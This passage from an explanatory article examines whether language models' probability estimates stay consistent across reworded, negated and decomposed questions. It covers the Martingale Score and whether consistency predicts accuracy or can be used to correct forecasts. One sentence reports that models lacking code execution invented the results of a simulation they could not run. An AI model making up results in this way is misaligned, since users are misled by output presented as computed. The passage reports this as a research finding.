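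The leans that did exist went in different directions. A claim with several parts is a conjunction, true only if every part is true. On these claims, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were an average of 0.22 log-odds above its decompositions when the prompt gave all the numbers, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's were 0.19 above when the prompt described the evidence in words. Both results fit a tendency to overrate conjunctions. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were 0.32 below its decompositions on the same items in words. Potash concludes that the failures probably come from each model's own training rather than from a shared heuristic, but warns that results for individual groups of items are only suggestive.

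This is evidence against a common cause for these particular failures, but it is less informative about a pull toward 0.5, because the law of total probability is not very sensitive to such a pull. Suppose a condition has a probability of 0.8, and the event has a probability of 0.9 if the condition holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. The true probability of the event is then 0.74. With N = 10 and b = 1, the direct answer falls to 0.70 and the decomposition to 0.75 × 0.833 + 0.25 × 0.167 = 0.667, so the residual is only 0.033. The residual would be −0.033 if the condition had a probability of 0.2, and zero if it had a probability of 0.5.

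A shared pull could therefore produce small residuals that vary in direction from item to item, which would look like item-specific errors. It couldn't easily make two models lean in opposite directions on the same items, because the models would have to disagree about which conditions were more likely than not.

Potash's models were also most inconsistent on different kinds of items. DeepSeek's persistent inconsistency was larger on items that stated every probability as a number (0.36 in log-odds, against 0.19 on items that used words). Gemini's was larger on items that used words (0.35, against 0.09). Gemini seems to have trouble turning phrases like "almost always correct" into the same numbers each time, while DeepSeek is inconsistent even when there are no phrases to convert. The confidence intervals overlap, so this contrast is tentative.

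### A right answer to a different question

Sometimes a residual is precise enough to identify the mistake. One of Potash's items describes 300 batteries from two production lines. The question is how many would have kept over 80% of their capacity if technicians had charged every battery slowly.

| Production line | Charged slowly | Of those, kept capacity | Charged fast | Of those, kept capacity |
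|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 139 | 110 | 23 | 3 |
| Newer | 57 | 22 | 81 | 36 |

Among the batteries that technicians actually charged slowly, 132 of 196 kept their capacity, or 67.35%. But 139 of those 196 came from the older line, whose batteries did much better with slow charging than the newer line's did. To find out what would happen if all 300 were charged slowly, we have to weight each line by its share of the whole population. The older line made 54% of the batteries and the newer line 46%, so the answer is

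0.54 × (110/139) + 0.46 × (22/57) = 0.605.

DeepSeek's direct answer of 0.6735, mentioned earlier, was the observed rate. In other calls it gave the correct share for each production line and the correct success rate within each, which together imply 0.605. GLM made the same mistake on the same item when it answered 0.375 for fast charging. That is the observed rate, 39 in 104, but its other answers implied the correct 0.275.

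Both models had all the information they needed, and each correctly answered the question about the other charging method, so both were able to make the adjustment. The question was what would happen if the technicians intervened, but the models answered as if it were about what the technicians had observed.

A tester can check for misreadings by calculating the most likely wrong answers in advance. For a question about a conditional probability, one such answer is the probability that both events happen. If the model's answer matches one of these to four digits, that is much better evidence of a misreading than a large residual alone, and rewording the question may prevent the error.

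### Facts that each call looks up afresh

Biologists group bird species into genera, genera into families, and families into orders, so a genus can't contain more species than its family, or a family more than its order. When models estimate the species counts in separate sessions, some of their estimates break these limits.

The rule also applies to a model's uncertainty. If the model gives a low, middle and high estimate for each group (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), each estimate for the genus must be no higher than the matching one for the family. Wide ranges don't excuse a contradiction between the middle estimates.

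Nesting requires only that a genus have no more species than its family. A stricter test requires the species counts for all of a family's genera to add up to the family's total. Joy's test of customer requests had this form. The authorities that maintain the official bird lists keep splitting and merging species, so two calls to the model could follow different lists. The tester should therefore name one list and edition in every question.

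To prevent contradictions between conversations, Filbry and colleagues recommend that systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their current probabilities that persists across conversations and that people can inspect.

They also found errors with a different cause, which a record wouldn't fix. In a harder version of their protein task, finding the probabilities required a computer simulation. Without a way to run code, models identified the need for a simulation and then made up its results. Invented results have no reason to match from one call to the next. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. If a residual disappears once the model can run code, the calculation was probably the cause.

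### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

Consistency also applies to one belief over time. In the textile plant example, suppose someone who puts the chance of closing at 0.307 is about to find out whether the Gazette is a careful source. The news will move that chance to either 0.114 or 0.374, but the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.307. This is the law of total probability, applied to what someone might learn next:

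expected future belief = present belief.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. A rational person can expect to change their mind, but not in a known direction. Someone who expects to assign a probability of 0.4 after hearing the news should assign 0.4 already.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this identity into a test of models' reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o, reads each step of the reasoning and estimates how strongly the first model seems to believe the statement in question, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fit a straight line to many pairs of beliefs:

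change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average rise by 0.05 more (or fall by 0.05 less) than one that starts at 0.3. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call *entrenchment*, while a negative score means beliefs tend to move toward each other. A score of zero doesn't prove the updates are rational, because a model that raised every belief by 0.1 would also get zero.

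He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasts, on controversial opinions from an internet forum, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

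A positive score does not necessarily mean that a model grew more confident in its first opinion as it reasoned. A model that was 90% sure from the start might open with cautious general remarks and state its view only at the end. GPT-4o would then record a rising belief, even though the model's confidence had stayed the same and only its wording had become more explicit.

Errors in reading the beliefs create another problem. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that random errors push the score below zero even for a perfectly rational agent. If the reader overestimates a belief at one step, the belief will seem to fall at the next. Write v for the variance of the true beliefs and e for the variance of the errors. A rational agent's score then tends toward

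−e / (v + e),

which is −0.2 if v is 0.04 and e is 0.01. To correct this, Akke and colleagues bring in the belief from one step earlier, whose reading error has nothing to do with the errors in the current update. They divide the covariance between that earlier belief and the update by its covariance with the current belief. For a simulated rational agent, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero.

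This bias can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because independent reading errors would, if anything, have made the models look less entrenched than they were.

Yet Akke and colleagues found the reverse of entrenchment in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. Their scores were negative even after the correction, and the researchers interpret this as overreaction to new data. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones.

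The two findings are compatible because the models that He and colleagues tested were mostly thinking further about information they already had, while the ones choosing experiments kept receiving results. Both scores also depend on the quality of the starting beliefs. The martingale identity holds when we average over outcomes using the agent's own probabilities, but a tester sees the actual outcomes. An agent that starts out overconfident and then updates correctly will often have to become less confident, which gives a negative score even though it never overreacts.

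### Matching a pattern to a cause

One residual can have several causes, so a check may remove only part of it. The checks in this table are most useful after the tester has averaged out the noise.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap grows with the number of surplus plus terms, but negations add up to 1 | A pull toward 50% | Split one event into two, three and five parts, and see whether the total rises steadily |
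| The gap changes sign when the wording changes | Noise | Average over more wordings |
| A few items have large gaps that persist, with no common direction | Mistakes specific to those items | Ask those items again and compare the answers one by one |
| The direct answer exactly matches a different quantity | A misread question | Calculate the tempting wrong answers in advance |
| The gap disappears when the model can see its earlier answers | No shared record between calls | Ask in one conversation, in both orders, and see whether the first answer determines the second |
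| The gap disappears when the model can run code | A calculation the model can't do unaided | Compare results with and without code |
| The gap depends on the form of the answer, as when models choose one gamble but price the other higher | Different responses to different formats | Ask for the same quantity in both formats |
| The earlier belief predicts the direction of the next change | Entrenchment, overreaction or badly calibrated starting beliefs | Calculate the corrected Martingale Score, with and without new evidence |

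## Does consistency show that the answers are right?

A gap between two answers sets a minimum on how wrong a model is. In the textile plant example, one invented model put the chance of closing at 0.25, while its other four answers implied 0.307. Wherever the correct probability lies, its distances from these two estimates must add up to at least 0.057, so at least one estimate is off by 0.0285 or more. In symbols, if e₁ is the error of the direct answer, e₂ the error of the decomposition and r the residual, then

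|r| ≤ |e₁| + |e₂|,

and the larger error is at least |r|/2. This is the triangle inequality, and it holds in log-odds as well as in probabilities.

The bound doesn't limit how large the errors can be. In the example, the decomposition was exactly right and the direct answer accounted for the whole gap. But the residual would have been the same if the correct probability were 0.9 and both estimates were far too low.

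The bound is also weaker for longer identities. The identity for "either" and "both" involves four answers, so a residual of 0.10 proves only that at least one of them is off by at least 0.025. The bound applies to an answer's distance from the correct probability, not from the eventual outcome. The plant either closes or stays open, so an answer of 0.25 will miss the outcome by at least 0.25 even if 0.25 is the correct probability.

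### Agreeing without knowing anything

A residual of zero does not show that answers are accurate, as the invented answers about Australia's capital showed. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the tests of negation, rewording and total probability (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). Such a forecaster also passes the test of "either" and "both", since 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5.

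They plausibly expect that passing a wide variety of checks is hard without a consistent model of the world, but that model needn't be accurate. A forecaster could treat every basic event as an independent coin toss and calculate all other probabilities from there, giving any two basic events a 25% chance of both happening and a 75% chance of at least one happening. Its forecasts would satisfy all seven of their equations even though it knew nothing about the events.

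For yes/no questions, we can work out exactly how much agreement reveals. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version gives the same facts in a different order and restates some of them with "behind". Let R be the share of puzzles where the model gets both versions right, D the share where it gets both wrong, and U the share where it gets exactly one right. Then

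R + D + U = 1, agreement = R + D, and accuracy = R + U/2.

If a model's answers are consistent on 90% of puzzles, U is 10%. The consistent answers could be all right, all wrong or anything in between, so the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If its answers are consistent on only 20% of puzzles, its accuracy must be between 40% and 60%. Consistency is therefore necessary for high accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

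In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, gave matching answers to 91% to 98% of puzzles with 8 to 32 people, but was right only about half the time because it nearly always answered "yes". Jiang and Zhai therefore also report how far agreement exceeds the level that such a habit would produce. If a model answers "yes" with frequency q, two unrelated answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 82% when q is 90%. This corrects for a fixed habit, but not for cases where a model misunderstands a particular puzzle in the same way both times.

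### Are more consistent models more accurate?

Real models don't answer 50% to everything, so the more consistent ones may still tend to be more accurate. To find out, Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. The forecasters combined eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different prompts. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

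The table gives the correlations for the seven equations and for all ten checks combined. "Profit" is the bettor's guaranteed profit and "SD" is the number of standard deviations, the two measures of inconsistency described earlier.

| Check | Does "always 50%" pass? | Market questions, profit | Market questions, SD | News questions, profit | News questions, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
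| Rewording | Yes | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Either and both | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total probability | Yes | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A and B) | No | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | No | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conditional, three events | No | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All ten checks | Yes for seven | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

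On the news questions, the equations that "always 50%" passes had almost no relation to accuracy, while the ones it fails had correlations with accuracy of 0.63 or more. One possible reason is that a forecaster that stays close to 50% has small residuals on the equations "always 50%" passes, even if its forecasts are inaccurate. This can't fully explain the difference, because "always 50%" also passes an inequality check that limits the probability of two events both happening, given the probability of each, and that check had correlations between 0.54 and 0.72.

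The individual correlations are uncertain because there were so few forecasters. With a dozen, for example, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, and the interval for −0.36 would include zero. The correlation also depends on the measure used. The same answers about total probability gave 0.20 with one measure and 0.77 with the other. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including them would have unfairly favoured their hypothesis.

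General ability could explain much of the correlation, since a better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, and found correlations of 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions. Combined consistency correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, so it may contain some information that a general knowledge test lacks. But with the profit measure, its correlations were only 0.07 and 0.11 higher, and MMLU is just one measure of ability. A stronger test would compare equally able models that differ in consistency.

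Part of the relation between accuracy and consistency is simple arithmetic. If a model gets 95% of yes/no questions right in each of two wordings, its two answers can differ on at most 10% of them. Faghih and colleagues found the expected pattern on the mathematics problems in MATH-500, with greater accuracy accompanied by greater consistency. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest of the six Qwen3 models they tested, solved 58.9% of the problems, and on 23.3% the grade for the original wording differed from the problem's most common grade. Qwen3 32B, the largest, solved 92.5%, and the grades differed on 6.2%.

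On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, the pattern reversed. The smallest model got almost no questions right, but its grades differed on only 9.1% of them. The largest got 4.2% right, and its grades differed on 15.0%. A model that gets no answers right can't lose a correct one when the wording changes, so it can look more stable than a model that gets a few right.

Newer models show a similar relation overall, but with large exceptions. The correlation between average residual and average error works out at about 0.57 for the seven models that Potash tested in 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 tied on average residual, so consistency gave no reason to prefer either, but Gemini's direct answers were off by an average of 0.73 in log-odds and GLM's by 0.41.

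A consistency test also can't rank models if nearly all of them pass it. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting, most models did very well on two consistency tests. One covered sets of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. The other covered chains of outcomes, such as bitcoin's price exceeding $200,000 and exceeding $220,000, where the second can't be more likely than the first.

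### One model with different prompts

Using a single model with many different prompts removes most of the differences in general ability. After comparing models, Oesterheld tried this with the critiques of philosophical arguments described earlier. Oesterheld measured competence by how often a model ranked two critiques in the wrong order, with some pairs counting more than others. The measure of inconsistency was the normalised squared gap between the model's scores for reworded critiques.

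| Comparison | Number compared | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same prompt | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5 Nano, different prompts and temperatures | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Claude Haiku 3, different prompts and temperatures | 105 | 0.027 | 0.78 |

The first result excludes one Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it cuts the correlation to 0.19, but the rank-order correlation barely changes, from 0.36 to 0.35. Even without the outlier, the relation is loose. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, was among the most consistent.

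Oesterheld considers the second result more important, because developers can change a prompt more easily than a model's general ability. If prompts that produce more consistent answers also produce more competent ones, a developer without an answer key could choose prompts by consistency. The evidence that the two are related in GPT-5 Nano is fairly strong, but a correlation of 0.24 means that consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in competence, so the most consistent of 116 prompts could easily be mediocre.

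Noise probably makes the relation between consistency and competence look weaker than it is. The confidence intervals for GPT-5 Nano's prompts were so wide that almost all of them overlapped, and random error in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero. If half the variation in each measure were noise, an underlying correlation of 0.48 would appear as 0.24. More samples might therefore make consistency a better guide to competence. Haiku 3 can't be used to test this, because Anthropic retired the model before Oesterheld could collect the remaining data.

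### Are a model's inconsistent answers the wrong ones?

A user who has already chosen a model needs to know which of its answers to doubt. Potash's items have exact correct probabilities, so the size of each residual can be compared with the error of the direct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the two for each model, and the average error when the residual was at most 0.1 and when it was more than 0.5. All errors and residuals are in log-odds.

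| Model | Correlation | Error, small residual | Error, large residual | Number with large residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

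Each model was tested on 130 question tuples. Direct answers with large residuals had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with small ones, so a large residual is a useful warning. Potash notes that part of this relation is mechanical, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. That part could be large. If the errors of the direct answer and the decomposition were unrelated, normally distributed and equally large, the size of the residual and the size of the direct answer's error would have a correlation of roughly 0.45, even if all items were equally hard.

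This makes the correlations weak evidence for a deeper link, such as models becoming inconsistent because they don't understand an item. The warning is still useful, because a user wants to find wrong answers whatever the reason for the correlation.

Mixing two kinds of items may also have raised the correlations. Both residuals and errors tended to be larger when the prompt described probabilities in words than when it gave numbers. Pooling the two kinds would therefore produce a correlation even if residuals and errors were uncorrelated within each kind. A reader could tell from a prompt's vague wording that the answer is less reliable, without a consistency test.

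A model can also be consistent but wrong when prompts are vague. If "usually" stands for 85% in Potash's hidden numbers and a model always takes it to mean 70%, its answers can all fit together and still be inaccurate. Even with residuals of at most 0.1, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41.

A large residual doesn't show which estimate to distrust. When residuals were large, the decomposition was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

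### Resampling, rewording or a change of context?

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared four ways to check a single answer on 16 models and six benchmarks. They asked the same question repeatedly, reworded it, asked the model to state its confidence, or put an irrelevant sentence before the question. As an example of the last method, they added "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. Such a sentence shouldn't change the answers, so they collected 30 answers with irrelevant sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the two sets differed.

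The table shows how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Resampling | Rewording | Change of context | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 | 0.532 |
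| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 | 0.542 |
| MMLU high school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.496 |

All three kinds of agreement did better than stated confidence, which was close to useless. Changing the context worked best every time, but its lead over plain resampling was sometimes small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.079. Rewording was slightly worse than resampling on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the language model writing the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning of the original wording.

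It isn't obvious why changing the context works so well. A model that guessed at random both with and without the extra sentence would have the same distribution of answers each time, so it should get a perfect score. Perhaps the distribution of a model's guesses rarely stays the same when the context changes. Or two samples of 30 widely scattered answers may tend to differ by chance, in which case the method partly measures the same scatter as resampling.

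Resampling can help a user decide which answers to check first, but 80% agreement doesn't mean an 80% chance of being correct. On SimpleQA, resampling separated right from wrong answers fairly well (0.792), but the average gap between its agreement score and the actual accuracy was 0.393. Changing the context reduced that gap to 0.166.

### When wrong answers are stable

The less often wrong answers pass a consistency test, the more a pass should raise our confidence in an answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and its right answers pass 90% of the time. If its wrong answers pass 40% of the time, an answer that passes has a 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.16) = 77% chance of being right, and one that fails has a 20% chance. If wrong answers pass 85% of the time, an answer that passes has a 61% chance of being right, almost the same as the 60% chance before the test.

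The statistics questions seem closer to the second case. Wu and colleagues found that models tended to give stable but wrong answers to a substantial group of them, which would explain why every method did badly on that benchmark. They warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong", and they suspect that these questions trigger misconceptions the models share.

Misconceptions may also explain why an older study found little correlation between consistency and accuracy. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested models on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular false beliefs. Among the smaller models, from Meta's OPT family, consistency rose with size while accuracy fell. Between the smallest model and one about 50 times as large, one score for consistency across reworded questions rose from 4.1 to 24.4, while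 an accuracy score fell from 43.3 to 37.8. The larger model may have learned the false beliefs better and repeated them more reliably.

This study is weak evidence about current models because it used models from 2023 or earlier, and its correlations came from the answers of a single GPT-3 model. Raj and colleagues also measured accuracy by automatically comparing answers with reference texts. Their two accuracy measures had a correlation of only 0.41 with each other, so measurement error could have hidden a real relation between accuracy and consistency.

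Jiang and Zhai provide clearer evidence, because they changed a model directly. They disabled four attention heads (components that pass information between the words of a text) in Qwen3-8B and tested it on the puzzles about people in a line. Agreement between its answers to the original and rewritten puzzles rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original puzzles and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the rewritten ones.

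We can use their equations to work out where the extra agreement came from.

| Outcome for a pair of puzzles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Both wrong | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| One right, one wrong | 19.0% | 7.0% |

Nearly all of the pairs that stopped disagreeing seem to have become wrong in both versions. Jiang and Zhai's measurements suggest that the model gave the same answer more often because it had less information about each puzzle. Disabling the heads removed about 40% of the signal that separated puzzles with the answer "yes" from those with the answer "no", while disabling random heads removed at most 3%.

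Training for accuracy, by contrast, raised both accuracy and agreement. When Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B with rewards that in practice depended only on correct answers, its average accuracy on 12 kinds of comparison it hadn't seen in training rose from about 61% to 86%, and agreement rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. Two right answers to the same yes/no question always match, so large gains in accuracy also increase agreement. But agreement can rise without accuracy improving, and Yuan and colleagues warn that simple ways of forcing forecasts to agree can even reduce accuracy.

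## Does making the answers agree make them more accurate?

The theorem behind Hess and Levine's measure of incoherence, described earlier, seems to guarantee that making the answers agree makes them more accurate. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total Brier score however events turn out.

In the earlier example, a model gave an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, and the nearest coherent forecast was 0.45 and 0.55. Geometry explains why the total improves. If we plot the answers as the point (0.5, 0.6), the total Brier score is the squared distance to (1, 0) if the event happens and to (0, 1) if it doesn't. All coherent answers lie on the straight line between those two points. The shortest path from the model's point to the line meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem

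old total score = new total score + squared length of the path.

The squared length is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, so the total falls by that amount whether or not the event happens.

The guarantee covers only the total of the two scores. If the event happens, the correction worsens the score for the event's forecast from 0.25 to 0.3025, because it lowers a probability that was already too low. The score for the negation's forecast improves by slightly more, from 0.36 to 0.3025. The correction can also make a single forecast worse on average. If the event's true chance is 50%, the original answer was right, and changing it to 45% raises its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2525.

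Data from Yuan and colleagues show that the guaranteed improvement in a pair's total score can fail to improve forecasts on the questions a user cares about. They had GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and their negations. Its average Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negations, and the average squared residual was 0.047. We can calculate from these figures that moving every pair to the nearest coherent forecast would lower the average total for a pair by half the squared residual, from 0.328 to 0.305. The two forecasts in a coherent pair always have the same Brier score, so the average would be about 0.152 for both the original questions and the negations. Forecasts on the negations would improve a great deal, but those on the original questions would get very slightly worse (0.1524 instead of 0.1517).

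### Which of two conflicting answers is closer to the truth?

A user who knew which answer was better could keep that one instead of averaging the two. Potash compared each model's direct answers and decompositions with the exact probabilities for 130 question tuples. The table gives the average errors in log-odds.

| Model | Error of direct answer | Error of decomposition | Decomposition closer |
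|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% |

For every model, the decomposition was closer to the truth in fewer than half of cases. These percentages may exaggerate the advantage of direct answers, because the two estimates were often nearly equal and rounding could decide which was closer. For the textile plant, a model that answered every question correctly to two decimal places would give a direct answer of 0.31 and a decomposition of 0.302. The correct probability is 0.307, so the direct answer would be closer.

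Average error is a better guide, and by that measure switching to decompositions would have helped Gemini, made almost no difference to GPT and Grok, and made the other four models worse. A decomposition combines several answers, along with their errors. When the prompt stated every number, the models' least accurate answers were the probabilities of the conditions, such as the Gazette being careful, with an average error of 0.13. The average error for the probability of the event under each condition was 0.07.

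Averaging the two estimates in log-odds is safer than always choosing the decomposition. The error of the average can't exceed the average of the two errors, so for Gemini it would have been at most about 0.70, better than the 0.73 for direct answers. But no compromise between the estimates can remove an error they share. GPT's two estimates differed by only 0.08 on average, so reconciling them could have reduced its average error of 0.34 by at most 0.08.

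Decompositions seem to do better on surveys, where estimates built up from many subgroups are often more accurate than direct ones. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy, and found that it persisted when they divided the population differently and when they changed the estimation task. They conclude that models have information about subgroups that they don't reliably use when asked about the whole population.

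The kind of question may explain the difference from Potash's results. A model that reasons about the textile plant can consider both possibilities about the Gazette before answering, so asking about them separately adds little, but a model asked how many people in a country support a policy is less likely to work through dozens of subgroups. The weights may also matter, because a tester who takes subgroup sizes from a census avoids the kind of estimate that Potash's models did worst on.

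Accurate totals don't prove that a model's subgroup estimates are accurate, because errors can cancel. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that matches a population's total exactly but swaps the estimates for its two halves. Suppose 80% of the younger half and 20% of the older half support a policy, and the model estimates 20% and 80%. Each estimate is off by 60 percentage points, yet they average to the correct 50%.

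*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tested models on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a description of a person to imitate. The descriptions didn't consistently bring the overall results closer to those of real respondents. They mainly affected the results for a few questions and for subgroups with little data.

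### Correcting forecasts with the bettor's prices

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its own inconsistencies, called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, it takes four steps:

1. It writes related questions whose answers must satisfy an identity with the answer to the original.
2. It puts each question to an ordinary language model separately.
3. It finds the new prices that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit from the model's answers.
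4. It returns the new price for the original question.

The new prices are coherent. They also have a better total score than the model's answers whatever happens, this time under the logarithmic score.

Given two wordings of one question, ArbitrageForecaster averages the model's two answers in log-odds. If the model answers 0.5 and 0.6, ArbitrageForecaster returns about 0.55. Its own answers can still be inconsistent. When someone asks it the second wording, it writes a third, and if the model answers 0.7 to that one, ArbitrageForecaster returns about 0.65 for the same question.

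Applying the procedure again to its own output makes the answers more consistent, but the number of model calls grows exponentially. One round with all ten checks takes 49 calls per question. Four rounds would take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million, which Paleka and colleagues estimate would cost $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. They therefore tested only one or two checks at a time.

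The table shows their results on news questions after four rounds or, for total probability, after four successive corrections using different related questions. The middle columns give the bettor's average guaranteed profit in dollars. Lower values are better throughout.

| Identity used for correction | Negation | Rewording | Total probability | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
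| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every correction made the forecasts more consistent with the identity it used. Correcting with negations cut the profit on negation pairs by almost 90%, but it more than doubled the profit on the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting with rewordings or total probability made them slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on checks that the correction didn't use.

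Negations may have reduced accuracy because GPT-4o-mini forecast them badly, as GPT-5.1 did in the ForecastBench data, so averaging mixed worse answers into better ones. If the errors of two estimates are unrelated and average zero, their average has a lower expected squared error than the first estimate only if the second's expected squared error is less than three times the first's. Rewordings probably meet this condition more often, since they are usually about as easy to answer as the original question.

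### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

These corrections use only the probabilities, not the evidence behind them. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two forecasts about one candidate's margin of victory. The reasoning for one might focus on how the party chose its candidate, and the reasoning for the other on polls and the economy. Someone who read both explanations could combine the evidence instead of averaging the numbers.

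Their method gives this job to a second model. GPT-5.1 first forecasts each question and about six related ones, and explains its reasoning each time. Besides the negation and the siblings described earlier, the related questions include a series of events that each imply the next. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, then reads everything and produces new forecasts. Yuan and colleagues trained it on earlier questions whose outcomes they knew, using a penalty with three roughly equal parts:

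- the Brier score on the original questions
- the size of the inconsistencies among the related forecasts
- the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts

On new questions, the average Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares the full method with versions that lack one component and with simpler methods. "Inconsistency" here covers negations and longer lists of outcomes where exactly one must happen.

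| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% |

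The gains in accuracy and consistency seem to have come from different parts of the method. Removing the explanations eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but left the new forecasts almost as consistent. Without the penalty for inconsistency, the forecasts were much less consistent but just as accurate. Removing the related questions also made no detectable difference to accuracy. Yuan and colleagues are right that they needed all three components to get both benefits, but these results don't suggest that greater consistency caused the greater accuracy.

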